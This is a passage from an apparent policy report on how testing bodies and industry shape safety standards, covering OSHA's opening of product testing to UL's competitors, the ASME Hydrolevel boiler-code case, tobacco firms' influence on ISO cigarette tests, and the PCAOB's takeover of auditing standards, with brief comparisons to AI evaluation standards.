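OSHA changed who could test products but did not change the test standards. UL had developed most of the standards in use, and ANSI, which approves American national standards, had approved them. One prospective competitor told OSHA that it used only these standards because it wrote none of its own. Under the new rule, laboratories could use any suitable ANSI standard, but OSHA had to evaluate more unusual standards before laboratories could use them. UL's competitors could therefore test products against standards UL had written. OSHA kept the right to forbid a standard that made workers less safe, but it could not rewrite one.

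### The exemption and the third lawsuit

UL and Factory Mutual did not have to apply for recognition at first. OSHA recognised them "temporarily" for five years, until 13 June 1993. (Compliance Engineering Magazine says July, but OSHA's notice on UL's recognition gives June.) OSHA was concerned that employers might otherwise be unable to buy approved equipment while it examined the two laboratories, and that their applications would delay everyone else's.

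OSHA granted MET recognition in May 1989 (*MET Electrical Testing Co., Inc.; Recognition as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory*, 1989). MET could certify against a few dozen listed standards, and only at its Baltimore laboratory. UL could use any standard and open new laboratories in Hong Kong, Taiwan and Japan without asking permission. UL also accepted test data from some of its customers. OSHA's lead auditor later warned in an internal memo that programmes that accepted customers' data appeared to go beyond the agency's rules.

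The magazine says MET had to wait for approval whenever it wanted to add a standard or change an old one. Under the 1988 rule, however, a recognised laboratory could start using a revised standard immediately, subject to a later veto, and did not have to report revisions of ANSI standards at all. The regulator's records do support MET on additions. In August 1996, OSHA was still processing MET's February 1994 request for more standards (OSHA, 1996). The final decision, *MET Laboratories, Inc* (OSHA, 1996), came that November, almost three years after the request, though MET had amended the request twice in the meantime.

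The exemption also lasted beyond its five years. Under the 1988 rule, a laboratory that applied for renewal on time kept its recognition until OSHA reached a decision. Factory Mutual applied in October 1992, but OSHA's reports on its two sites date from April 1994 and March 1995, according to OSHA (1995). The same clause applied to MET, whose renewal took more than three years, but OSHA had examined MET before recognising it and had never formally examined Underwriters Laboratories or Factory Mutual.

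MET sued for the third time in January 1994. UL joined the case and argued that OSHA's job was to protect workers, so it had no authority to correct unfairness between competitors. MET replied that OSHA itself had caused the unfairness. Young (1995) ruled in *MET Laboratories, Inc. v. Reich* on 3 February 1995 that the court could enforce the 1983 settlement, and ordered OSHA to complete its reviews of UL and Factory Mutual quickly.

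A month later, OSHA published *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Clarification of the Types of Programs and Procedures* (1995). The notice allowed eight procedures besides the basic one, in which a laboratory does all the testing itself. OSHA's *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (1999) lists these eight. Under some of them, a laboratory may accept test data from the manufacturer if it controls and audits how the manufacturer produces the data. OSHA recognised UL on 29 June 1995, after the notice.

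The notice was less of a reversal than Compliance Engineering Magazine claims. The magazine presents it as OSHA changing its rules to suit UL, partly on the grounds that the 1988 rule confined testing to "duly accredited laboratories". But that phrase comes from the 1984 proposal, and OSHA dropped the requirement. The 1988 rule expected most laboratories to do their own testing but expressly did not require it. MET could also use the same procedures as UL. Still, letting manufacturers supply the data on their own products stretched the idea of independence quite far.

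### The law or the standards?

How much of UL's advantage came from having its name in the rules, and how much from writing the standards? OSHA's 1988 estimates of what testers earned each year from the tests its rules required give a rough picture of the market before competition:

| Tester | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|
| UL | $50 million |
| Factory Mutual | $5 million |
| Other independent laboratories | $5–10 million |
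| Laboratories affiliated with manufacturers | $10–35 million |

Excluding the manufacturers' laboratories, UL had between 77 and 83 percent of the revenue. In 1995, Compliance Engineering Magazine put UL's share of certificates at 80 percent or more for electrical appliances and similar equipment, and well over 90 percent for components. Revenue and certificates are different measures, so these figures can't show whether UL's share rose or fell. But UL remained dominant seven years after OSHA deleted its name from the rules. This is a slightly unfair test of the new rule, because UL's exemption lasted until June 1995 and its rivals had not yet competed on equal terms.

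Because the rules named the laboratories whose approval counted, an employer could not legally rely on MET's approval of a fire extinguisher for an explosives truck, however well MET had tested it. UL's standards did not shut rivals out in the same way, since anyone could test to them, but OSHA would not accept the rivals' certificates.

Writing standards helped UL less directly. It was willing to certify new products that had no published standard, and some of the standards it used were still drafts intended for ANSI. A laboratory that relied on published standards would have had to wait, and by the time UL published its standard, the first manufacturers might already have been UL's customers.

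Factory Mutual also wrote standards and had its name in the rules, yet it earned a tenth as much from these tests. UL covered far more products. In a 1977 count of consumer product certification that Rawie cites, UL certified 212 types, while the next organisation on the list, the American Gas Association, certified 20.

Manufacturers went to UL not only because of OSHA's rules but also because they needed certificates for local building codes and insurers. Many codes called for approval by a "nationally recognized" body, and critics told the Senate that local officials took this to mean a few well-known laboratories. Rawie mentions the suggestion that officials did so because they had no detailed criteria for judging others. UL replied that 17 of the 18 states that had formally interpreted their requirements accepted other laboratories, and that it led the market because it gave good service.

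The law probably explains why rivals could not enter the workplace market, and UL's reputation and range explain most of why customers stayed after rivals were allowed in. Decades of writing standards must have helped to build that reputation. Nobody can say how much, because every laboratory named in the rules also wrote standards, so none of them can serve as a comparison.

### What competition did for safety, prices and waiting times

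There is little evidence on results, and there seem to be no accident figures that compare the old system with the new one. In 1988 OSHA concluded that the old system had produced safe equipment, and it expected the new one to do the same. Partly because commenters had worried that incompetent laboratories would enter the market, OSHA decided to examine each applicant itself instead of letting laboratories declare themselves qualified. It can also withdraw recognition, as it did in 2008 with Applied Research Laboratories (ISHN, *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory*, 2008).

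OSHA argued, plausibly, that UL had little reason to keep its costs down, because a testing fee is such a small part of a product's total cost that even a large increase would rarely make a manufacturer give up the test. Slow testing cost manufacturers more than the fees did, because they couldn't sell a product while they waited. OSHA expected competition to reduce both fees and delays, but admitted that it had no quantitative basis for predicting a net benefit.

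Compliance Engineering Magazine reports, without giving figures, that by 1995 costs had fallen and waiting times had "dramatically improved". The claim is believable, since manufacturers could now get several quotes, but it comes from a source that sided with MET. Fewer laboratories entered than OSHA had hoped. It had expected 25 to 50 to apply, but the magazine counted "more than 10" recognised laboratories in 1995, and the introduction to a 2017 reprint counted "more than 15".

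More competition could also have made testing worse. Rawie warned in 1980 that manufacturers might shop around for the most lenient certifier, much as factories in Gujarat could. Common standards and OSHA's reviews make that harder, but the manufacturer still chooses and pays the laboratory.

### The FTC's broader rule

While OSHA was doing nothing about MET's application, the FTC proposed a general remedy. Its 1978 rule on standards and certification would have covered private standards bodies and certifiers in every industry, and would have required all certifiers to tell buyers which standard a seal was based on and what that standard left out. The FTC's report illustrates the need for this disclosure with a trade association's standard for lighted Christmas ornaments, which covered only the wiring. Parts of some ornaments turned out to be highly flammable.

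If a certifier was effectively the only one in its market and a government relied on its certificates, it would also have needed written procedures and an appeals system. It could not have discriminated unreasonably between customers, refused certificates on irrelevant grounds or required needless retests. If it also wrote standards, it would have had to act on valid complaints that they harmed competition. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote in a column, *National Council for a Fair Standard*, that standards bodies would also have had to notify the people a standard affected and give them a fair chance to take part.

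This would have dealt with UL's double role more directly than OSHA's rule did, and MET's Frier publicly supported it. But the FTC had based its case on individual incidents, about twenty of them involving certification, and had no industry-wide data. Certifiers disputed many of the incidents. The FTC said, for instance, that several states had required UL certification for all mobile homes. UL replied that every state with such a programme recognised at least three certifiers.

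The rule also had powerful opponents, because it affected hundreds of standards bodies and the large companies active in them. The Senate voted to stop it. Nader writes that one senator who voted to stop it didn't remember doing so and knew nothing about the subject. Congress then banned such rules in the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980.

The FTC's views also changed. In *The FTC and Voluntary Standards* (1985), its chairman, James Miller, argued that industry self-regulation was often better than government rules. He accepted that standards bodies could exclude competitors unreasonably, but preferred to advise them and to sue only in particular cases. MET succeeded where the FTC failed partly because it asked for much less. It wanted one agency to correct its own regulations, which the agency had already promised in writing to do.

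### UL after the split

UL itself eventually separated standards writing from testing. In 2022 it became three organisations: UL Standards & Engagement, a non-profit that develops the standards; UL Research Institutes, which does safety research; and UL Solutions, which sells testing and certification. UL Solutions listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024.

Technical committees now vote on the standards under rules published by UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE, 2025). The rules sort voting members into interest categories, such as manufacturers, suppliers, regulators, consumers and commercial users. Testers share a category with other standards organisations. Each organisation normally has one vote, so UL Solutions should have no more voting power than a rival laboratory.

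No category of members may hold more than half of a committee's seats, and ULSE aims for a maximum of 33 percent. The difference matters because a proposal needs two thirds of the votes, not counting abstentions. If a committee has 30 members and all of them vote, a proposal needs 20 votes. A category with 15 seats could not pass a proposal alone, but it could block any proposal, including one to remove an unnecessary test. A category with nine seats, the most that the 33 percent target allows, could not pass or block a proposal alone.

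As at ISO, a vote against a standard needs a technical reason, and it doesn't count if the reason concerns certification rather than the text.

ULSE's staff have considerable power even without votes. They usually chair the committees, and the chair appoints the members, decides which category each belongs to, and can send a proposal back instead of putting it to a ballot. Appeals go to ULSE itself, and its 2025 revision limited them to administrative matters. The same revision ended formal interpretations, which removed an advantage that UL's glossary had reserved for UL. Anyone who finds a requirement unclear must now propose a better wording for the committee to vote on.

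The most important remaining link is ownership. UL Standards & Engagement owned all of UL Solutions before the listing. It sold some of its shares but kept a controlling majority, so it still had a financial interest in how much testing UL Solutions sold, as UNE did in Spain when it owned AENOR. The two organisations also share a name, which may help UL Solutions with customers, as BSI's name may help its certification business. But UL Standards & Engagement stresses that any nationally recognised laboratory may test to its standards, and names two of UL Solutions' competitors, Intertek and CSA. UL Solutions can also still bypass the committees, as it did with UL 3115.

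## How interested parties shaped the boiler code and the cigarette test

Formal interpretations of a standard, which UL Standards & Engagement gave up in 2025, can help a company as much as a seat on the drafting committee. In 1971, one unofficial letter about the American boiler code turned customers away from a new safety device. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit with over 90,000 members, writes the code. By the early 1980s, 46 states and all but one Canadian province had adopted it, according to the US Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982). A boiler part that seemed to violate the code was therefore very hard to sell.

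### A loaded question about a boiler part

A heating boiler that runs short of water can overheat and explode. The code required every boiler to have a low-water fuel cutoff, which stops the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass on the outside of the boiler.

McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had led the market for these devices for about fifty years. Its cutoff used a floating bulb, which sank with the water and tripped a switch. In 1965 a new competitor, Hydrolevel, began to make a fixed probe with an electrode at the end. As long as water covered the electrode, a circuit stayed closed and the fuel kept flowing. But boiling water surges and bubbles, so it could briefly uncover the probe even when the boiler was safely full. Hydrolevel added a delay of 60 to 90 seconds to stop the boiler from cutting out each time, according to the US Court of Appeals for the Second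 Circuit in *Hydrolevel Corp. v. American Soc. of Mechanical Engineers, Inc* (1981).

Whether such a delay is dangerous depends on the height of the probe. If the water falls by at most 2 cm a minute, it can fall at most 3 cm in 90 seconds, so a probe 3 cm above the critical line will always stop the fuel in time. A probe exactly at the line could let the water fall 3 cm too far.

In early 1971 a large customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, decided to switch from M&M to Hydrolevel. M&M's vice president for research, John James, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that wrote and interpreted this part of the code. The chairman was T. R. Hardin, an executive vice president of the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, the country's leading boiler insurer. In March, James and two other M&M executives met Hardin, and they decided to send ASME a question about time delays. James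 and Hardin drafted it in a way they expected would produce a negative answer.

They asked ASME whether the cutoff had to work immediately when the water reached the line, or whether it could have a delay and work once the water was somewhere below the line. They left out a third possibility, which was to use a delay safely by mounting the probe higher up.

Another M&M vice president signed the letter. ASME's staff secretary passed it to Hardin, who chaired the responsible subcommittee. Under ASME's procedures, a chairman could answer without consulting the subcommittee if he treated the answer as an "unofficial communication", and Hardin did so. He wrote that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. The secretary signed this answer without checking it and sent it on ASME's letterhead on 29 April 1971. The US Court of Appeals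 for the Second Circuit later pointed out that Hardin's conclusion didn't follow from the code, because a probe could sit high enough to allow for the delay.

M&M told its salesmen to warn customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code. Hydrolevel found out months later from a former customer and demanded a correction in March 1972. By then James had become chairman of the subcommittee, which voted to confirm the first part of Hardin's letter. In June, more than thirteen months after that letter, the full committee wrote to Hydrolevel that the code did not prohibit time delays, but also that it "confirmed the intent" of the earlier answer. It added a warning about delays that James had suggested. The warning was only that the fuel must stop before the water falls too far. This was sound engineering, but it did little to help a salesman reassure a nervous customer.

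Hydrolevel went on losing business. After the Wall Street Journal wrote about its troubles in 1974, ASME investigated and concluded that all its officials had acted properly. It never discovered that James had helped write the question. James revealed this when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975, and Hydrolevel sued within a few months. Before the trial, it sold everything it owned except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

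### Was the inspection company to blame?

Hardin's employer, Hartford, inspected boilers as well as insuring them, which made him the nearest thing to a tester in this affair. But his answer didn't require anyone to buy another inspection or save Hartford any testing work it would otherwise have lost. M&M stood to gain instead. An M&M executive later recommended keeping James on because of his skill in getting code committees to "legislate" in favour of the company's products, and called this "a planned strategy for the business".

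Hardin's motives are less clear. A boiler insurer pays when a boiler explodes, so he could have had honest doubts about any device that kept the fuel flowing for another 90 seconds. That would explain a cautious answer, but not why he helped one manufacturer write the question he was going to answer. The conglomerate ITT also owned a controlling interest in Hartford and bought M&M within the year. If Hardin knew about the purchase in advance, he had a reason to help a future sister company. The US Supreme Court mentions this link only in a footnote and draws no conclusion from it.

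Article 31 of the AI Act keeps notified bodies out of AI development but does not mention their sister companies. An inspector's owner may therefore profit from a clause in a standard even if the inspector does not.

The case also shows a gap in the AIUC founders' argument that an insurer can be trusted to set requirements because it pays the claims. An insurer loses nothing if a rule keeps out a safe product. If every boiler in the country had used M&M's float instead of Hydrolevel's probe, Hartford would have had extra explosions to pay for only if the float was the worse device. So having to pay claims wouldn't have stopped Hartford from helping to exclude Hydrolevel.

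The case shows how much power ASME gave to one volunteer, who could have worked for anybody. Hardin did not have to show the inquiry to the other members of the subcommittee. If a laboratory that tested cutoffs had seen it, the laboratory would probably have asked at once how high the probe was. None of this shows that testers are harmless on committees.

### Why ASME had to pay

ITT settled for $725,000 and Hartford for $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost. The jury put Hydrolevel's losses at $3.3 million. The judge subtracted the $800,000 in settlements and tripled the rest, as American antitrust law allows, for a total of $7.5 million. The appeals court upheld the verdict but ordered a new trial on the amount, and ASME eventually settled for $4.75 million.

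Before that, ASME took the question of its liability to the Supreme Court, which ruled against it six to three in May 1982. The majority relied on "apparent authority", the principle that an organisation that lets people appear to speak for it is responsible for what they say in that role, even if they are acting only for themselves. ASME had argued that it should be liable only if it had approved Hardin's conduct or if Hardin had meant to benefit ASME. Justice Harry Blackmun replied that the first rule would reward ASME for knowing as little as possible about its volunteers, and that the second was irrelevant because a competitor suffers the same harm whomever the volunteer means to help.

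Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, thought this was far too harsh on a non-profit society that answered 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone. He argued that one fraudulent answer could ruin the society, and that it might stop answering questions to protect itself. Powell also thought it unfair that the company that profited from the fraud had settled for so much less than the original judgment against ASME.

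He was right about the unfairness, but ASME kept answering questions. In response to the lawsuit, it began publishing all written technical inquiries with its answers, and the closer scrutiny led it to correct a few of those answers. Under such a system, Hydrolevel could have read Hardin's letter instead of hearing about it from a customer it had already lost. The majority also left standards bodies some protection by noting that the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation with reasonable support in health or safety.

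Manufacturers can also win by bringing more people to the vote, as American steel companies did in 1980. The National Fire Protection Association writes the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt as law. Testing laboratories had seats on the code's panels. One panel had approved plastic conduit, a tube that protects electrical wiring, but the proposal still needed a majority at the annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to sign up new members to vote against it, and the companies and their sales agents filled the meeting. Allied alone paid the dues and expenses of 155 people, and the proposal lost by four votes, according to the Department of Justice and FTC's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*. A jury awarded the maker of the plastic conduit $3.8 million. Allied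 argued that it had only done what lobbyists do with a legislature, which antitrust law permits. The US Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988) rejected this defence and held that following the association's own rules did not by itself make the conduct lawful.

### A machine that leaves the holes open

In both American cases, the victim was a competitor that could sue. When cigarette makers influenced the test for their own products, smokers had the most to lose, and they didn't know a committee existed.

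EU law limits the smoke of one cigarette to 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide (DutchNews.nl, 2019). To check this, a laboratory puts cigarettes into a smoking machine and collects the particles from the smoke on a filter pad. The law prescribes ISO's settings for the machine, which takes a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute.

The problem lies mainly in the cigarette's filter. Many brands have tiny holes in the paper around it, which let in fresh air and dilute the smoke. The ISO machine leaves these holes open, but smokers often cover them with their fingers, as Euronews explains, or with their lips. Smokers also want a certain amount of nicotine. If the smoke is thin, they compensate, knowingly or not, by changing how they smoke, according to *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*, an Australian study. They may take bigger or more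 frequent puffs. So the "light" cigarettes that tested as mild on the machine were often much less mild in use.

The Canadian intense method uses bigger and more frequent puffs and blocks all the holes. The last two rows of this table give a simple calculation for two imaginary cigarettes, one without holes and one whose holes supply 80 percent of each puff as air:

| | ISO | Canadian intense |
|---|---|---|
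| Size of puff | 35 mL | 55 mL |
| Length of puff | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Time between puffs | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Filter holes | Open | Blocked |
| Undiluted smoke per minute, no holes | 35 mL | 110 mL |
| Undiluted smoke per minute, 80% air | 7 mL | 110 mL |

The Canadian machine draws about 3 times as much smoke per minute from the first cigarette as the ISO machine does, and about 16 times as much from the second. The gap for a whole cigarette would be smaller, because faster smoking burns it down sooner. The ISO machine draws a fifth as much smoke from the second cigarette as from the first, but the two cigarettes yield the same amount when the holes are blocked.

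The Dutch public health institute RIVM tested 100 cigarette brands with the Canadian method in 2018 and compared the results with the figures manufacturers had declared under the ISO method. Every brand's emissions were at least twice the declared figure, and some were over 20 times as high. The gap was largest for brands with low ISO figures, mainly because of their filter holes.

Marlboro Prime had the worst result. Under the Canadian method, it produced 26 times the tar and 17 times the nicotine stated on its label, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tar, nicotine in cigarettes far exceed official test results* (2018). At that ratio, a cigarette labelled 1 mg of tar would produce 26 mg, more than two and a half times the legal limit.

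Such results don't prove that the Canadian figure is the true one. People smoke differently, and *Characteristic Human Individual Puffing Profiles Can Generate More TNCO than ISO* found that a machine copying the puffing of some real smokers can produce more tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide (TNCO) than either method. Any standard machine test has to leave out such differences if two laboratories are to get the same result. The filter holes also make the ISO method unreliable for ranking brands under equal conditions, which its defenders can fairly say was its purpose, rather than measuring what anyone inhales. A smoker who chose the second cigarette in the table because it ranked lower would gain nothing from the choice once the holes were covered.

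### How the tobacco companies steered the committee

ISO set up its tobacco committee, TC 126, in 1968. Most of the committee's technical work came from CORESTA, a research organisation that industry chemists had founded in 1955 and that tobacco companies dominated. CORESTA developed a method, organised trials of it in several laboratories, and passed it to TC 126 to turn into an ISO standard. As a liaison organisation, CORESTA had no vote, but it supplied the drafts and could work through national standards bodies, many of whose delegates to the committee came from the tobacco industry. Of the 52 people at TC 126's plenary meeting in 1995, only seven, apart from two members of the secretariat, said they represented their national standards body. The chairman had worked for Imperial Tobacco and had helped develop ventilated filters.

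In 1993 a research employee of Philip Morris in Europe wrote to a senior manager that CORESTA and ISO were both "controlled by the industry". He estimated that TC 126 was about 80 percent industry and advised doing all the technical work in CORESTA and then having ISO endorse it. According to a Philip Morris document from 1990, the company preferred this approach to arguing with each government because national authorities often accepted a "precooked" solution from a credible international organisation unchanged.

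Another Philip Morris memo from 1993 describes what the company gained. The European Community had decided to limit tar to 15 mg per cigarette. Philip Morris had anticipated this in 1988 and led a team from 23 markets that spent three years harmonising their different test methods. The new ISO method gave results about 1 mg lower for cigarettes at around 16 mg. Marlboro's measured tar fell from about 15.5 mg, just over the limit, to about 14.5 mg, though the memo's author noted that "no product change ever took place".

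An honest laboratory that followed the new method would get 14.5 mg, so Philip Morris didn't need anyone to falsify readings the way auditors in Gujarat had.

Competition between tobacco companies provided some check on the cigarette test, but only where their interests differed. In the early 1980s British American Tobacco sold a cigarette called Barclay, which had air channels along the filter that smokers' lips inevitably squashed or covered. It advertised Barclay as having 1 mg of tar, but the figure was 5 mg when the channels were blocked. Philip Morris protested, and the two companies fought over it at ISO meetings in Paris, Turkey and China. British American Tobacco replied that people got more from every ventilated cigarette than the machine did, so Barclay didn't deserve special treatment. That argument was damaging to the whole industry, and Philip Morris didn't want to pursue it.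 In 1989 the companies agreed that CORESTA would develop a new method for filters like Barclay's that left the measurements of ordinary cigarettes unchanged.

Government laboratories were less welcome. According to CORESTA minutes from 1996, some of them were "eager to have their say" at an ISO meeting that year. For hand-rolled cigarettes, CORESTA dealt with this by settling the test method before inviting outside laboratories to help validate it. The laboratories could then report whether the method gave consistent results, but it would be too late to ask whether it measured the right thing.

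These documents became public through American lawsuits against the industry. In a 2001 article, the public health researchers Bialous and Yach used them to argue that the industry effectively wrote ISO's tobacco standards. Baker (2014), in *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, objects that the article relied on a few highly selective quotations. The worry is reasonable, since critics will naturally pick the most embarrassing memos, and an employee who tells his boss that the company controls ISO may be boasting. There was also a legitimate case for harmonising test methods that differed between countries. But the attendance list doesn't depend on anybody's boasts, and the Marlboro memo gives figures from before and after the change. Even if the new method was technically better, a company with a product at 15.5 mg should not have led the work on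 it.

### Laboratories with a different method

Cigarette makers tested their own products and declared the results, so the tester was usually the company being tested. The cigarette test is therefore a poor example of testers capturing a standard to earn fees. Nobody in either case was trying to sell more tests. M&M used ASME's code to keep a competitor out, and the tobacco companies used ISO's method to keep their own products within the law.

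The independent laboratories in the World Health Organization's tobacco network, TobLabNet, were on the other side of the cigarette dispute and produced their own methods. In TobLabNet's intense smoking method, as in the Canadian one, the machine takes bigger and more frequent puffs than in the ISO method. RIVM concluded from its 2018 tests that the ISO method underestimates what smokers take in. It noted that the industry had largely influenced the committee behind that method, and recommended putting an independent method such as TobLabNet's into the law.

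The Dutch food and product safety regulator, the NVWA, then commissioned RIVM to test all filter cigarettes on the Dutch market with the WHO method. Levels were up to 15 times higher than with the ISO method. Every brand exceeded the limits for tar and carbon monoxide, and only three stayed within the limit for nicotine, according to RIVM's *Comparison between WHO Intense method and ISO method* (2023).

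Public laboratories also have an interest, because they will gain influence and probably some work if the EU adopts a method they already use. But RIVM published its comparison with the ISO figures, so readers can see how a change of method would affect the figures, and tobacco companies can repeat the tests. Using the WHO method doesn't require any laboratory's secret data or permission. Public institutes have less reason than a commercial certifier to please cigarette makers, who aren't their clients.

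In 2018 ISO published an intense method that uses the same puffs as the Canadian one and blocks all the filter's ventilation holes. Laboratories now use it alongside the older ISO method, as in *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products*. But EU law still prescribed the older method.

### The Dutch foundation's case

In the summer of 2018, Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, a Dutch foundation against youth smoking, and 14 other organisations asked the NVWA to enforce the limits on filter cigarettes as people actually smoke them. The NVWA refused, and the foundation went to court in Rotterdam. The court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice in case C-160/20.

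The foundation got only part of what it wanted. In February 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Filter cigarettes* that the ISO method was valid and binding on cigarette manufacturers. But the method did not bind the general public, including groups such as the foundation, because the EU had never published it in its Official Journal and anyone who wanted to read it had to get it from a standards body. Volpato's *Transparency and Legal Certainty of the References to International Standards* called the judgment a milestone for the legal status of global standards in EU legislation. It may have less effect on JTC 21's standards, which are formally voluntary.

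The Rotterdam court used the opening in November 2022. It found "strong indications" that filter cigarettes sold in the Netherlands might break the limits, and gave the NVWA six weeks to start making sure they complied, according to DutchNews.nl's *Cigarette testing method may downplay tar, nicotine content, court rules* (2022). The dispute continued, with Philip Morris, British American Tobacco, Japan Tobacco International and Imperial Brands all taking part, according to *Cigarette emissions*, an article on the French anti-smoking site Génération Sans Tabac. The case eventually returned to the Court of Justice.

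Eunews (2026) reports that the second ruling, in April 2026, requires the EU to provide free access to the official text of an international standard when it makes that standard compulsory to protect something like public health. The EU must also pay for that access. But the foundation had been able to obtain the ISO standards, so it could not insist on a different method. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?*, an article on a Dutch campaign site, concludes that the ISO method stays for now and that only the European Commission can end what it calls cheating.

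Free access would have helped the foundation criticise the method sooner, but the smoking machine would still have left the holes open. Changing the method will also force a decision about the tar limit, which no laboratory can make. If the EU adopted the WHO method and kept the limit of 10 mg, every filter cigarette that RIVM tested in 2023 would be illegal. If it raised the limit to match the new readings, the same cigarettes could stay on sale with more accurate figures. RIVM can measure how each choice would affect a brand, but elected politicians should decide whether to take that brand off the market.

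## Financial auditors and the loss of their power to set standards

The European Commission could take control of the cigarette test away from the industry but hasn't. The US Congress took a similar power from financial auditors in 2002, when it gave the job of setting standards for audits of listed companies to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Until then, American accountants had written those standards themselves, much as evaluators of AI models now devise their own methods.

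### How accountants came to write the rules for audits

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. The managers follow accounting standards when they record items such as leases and bad debts. The auditor checks the accounts under auditing standards, which cover matters such as how much evidence to collect and how to look for fraud.

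American accountants lost control of the accounting standards in 1973, when an independent board took over. They kept control of the auditing standards through a board of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national association. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the stock market, could have intervened but mostly left auditing standards to the AICPA. Companies paid their auditors, as they still do, and the audit firms reviewed one another's work.

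The AICPA's standards left a lot to judgment. One required an auditor to have "the degree of skill commonly possessed" by other auditors and to use it with reasonable care, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on General Responsibilities of the Auditor* (2024). Such a rule adapts easily to new kinds of business, but it measures auditors against each other. If most firms stopped asking for invoices because it took too long, a firm that did the same could claim to be no worse than its peers.

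### What went wrong at Enron and WorldCom

Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated four years of profits by $586 million. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work.

Enron had kept debts off its books by placing them in partnerships. The accounting rules allowed this if, among other conditions, outsiders had put up at least 3 percent of a partnership's capital, and in one important case they had put up less. A stricter auditing standard could not have changed the 3 percent requirement, which was an accounting rule, but it might have made Andersen check more carefully where the capital came from.

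In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom announced that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary costs, mostly fees for using other companies' lines, as investments. If a company pays $100 million in such fees, its profit should fall by $100 million that year, but if it records them as equipment that will last ten years, its profit falls by only $10 million.

An auditor could have found this by picking some of the items recorded as new equipment and asking for the invoices. The standards already required enough evidence to support an opinion, so this was mainly a failure to apply them. Andersen also accepted WorldCom's refusal to give it access to the computerised ledger.

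The standards also had a gap. WorldCom's staff moved the costs with journal entries, the individual bookkeeping changes that managers can use to alter results. An expert panel had recommended in August 2000 that auditors test such entries for signs of fraud, but the AICPA didn't require this until October 2002, after both scandals.

Proper checks on the auditors would have ended the problem sooner, whether it was a failure to apply the standards or a gap in them. But in January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy, Deloitte completed its review of Andersen and passed the firm.

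### A board of five with two accountants

In July 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which ended the profession's control over auditing standards and inspections for audits of listed companies. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) now writes those standards, inspects the firms that apply them, and can punish those firms. The Act also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

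Exactly two of the board's five members must be current or former certified public accountants. An accountant can chair the board only after at least five years out of practice. Members can't take money from an audit firm, apart from fixed payments such as a pension. Accountants therefore can't win a vote alone, or block one if the other three members agree. On a UL committee, by contrast, one interest group may hold half the seats and block any change. But the cap on accountants covers only the board, and its three other members may well defer to the two who have done audits.

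Audit firms also don't provide most of the PCAOB's money, which comes from a fee on listed companies and broker-dealers. SEC chair Paul Atkins says in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (2026) that the fee "functions as a tax". The SEC approves the PCAOB's budget each year, and for 2026 it approved $362.1 million, 9.4 percent less than the year before.

The board's standards take effect only if the SEC approves them. The SEC can also amend the board's rules itself, whereas the European Commission can reject a JTC 21 standard but not rewrite it. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010, the SEC has been able to dismiss board members without showing misconduct. So although Congress made the board independent of auditors, the board still depends heavily on the SEC.

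### The old text under a new owner

Audits had to continue while the PCAOB got started, so in April 2003 it adopted the AICPA's standards as interim rules. The board used the text as of 16 April, according to its *Pre-Reorganized Auditing Standards and Interpretations*, which meant that later AICPA revisions would not automatically apply to audits of listed companies. It promised to decide whether to keep, change or remove each standard.

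The AICPA remained involved in auditing standards after it lost the power to set them. When the PCAOB asked for comments in 2003, the AICPA's standards board recommended amendments to the interim text, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Institute Proposes Auditing Standards Changes to PCAOB* (2003). The PCAOB's *Board to Publish Interim Standards on Web Site* reports that the regulator needed the AICPA's consent to put the standards on its own website.

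The board replaced many of the standards over the years, but four of the most basic ones, on the auditor's responsibilities, independence, training and professional care, lasted until 2024. The board then combined and updated them in a single standard, AS 1000, which it said "reaffirmed" their general principles. The old text was evidently good enough for a public regulator to build on.

In an accompanying change, the board cut from 45 days to 14 the time auditors have to complete their files after issuing a report, partly to give them less opportunity to alter the files improperly.

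The profession's rules on quality control, meaning how a firm makes sure that all its audits are sound, lasted even longer. SEC (2024) approved QC 1000 to replace standards that the AICPA had developed decades earlier. QC 1000 was due to take effect in December 2025, but the PCAOB postponed it to 15 December 2026. The old rules were still in force in early December 2026, more than 23 years after the PCAOB adopted them as a temporary measure.

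This history suggests that a new AI standards body would probably begin with the evaluators' existing documents and might keep parts of them for decades. It doesn't prove that auditors delayed the work, because a small board has to choose what to rewrite first, and general principles can reasonably wait.

### The expensive standard of 2004

The board wrote its most controversial early standard itself. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required managers to assess their company's internal controls, safeguards such as a rule that two people must approve any large payment. The Act also required the auditor to report on those controls, but let the board decide how much checking the auditor had to do.

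Auditing Standard No. 2, adopted in March 2004, required auditors to give an opinion on the managers' assessment as well as on the controls themselves. Auditors also had to trace a transaction from beginning to end through every major process and obtain most of the important evidence through their own work.

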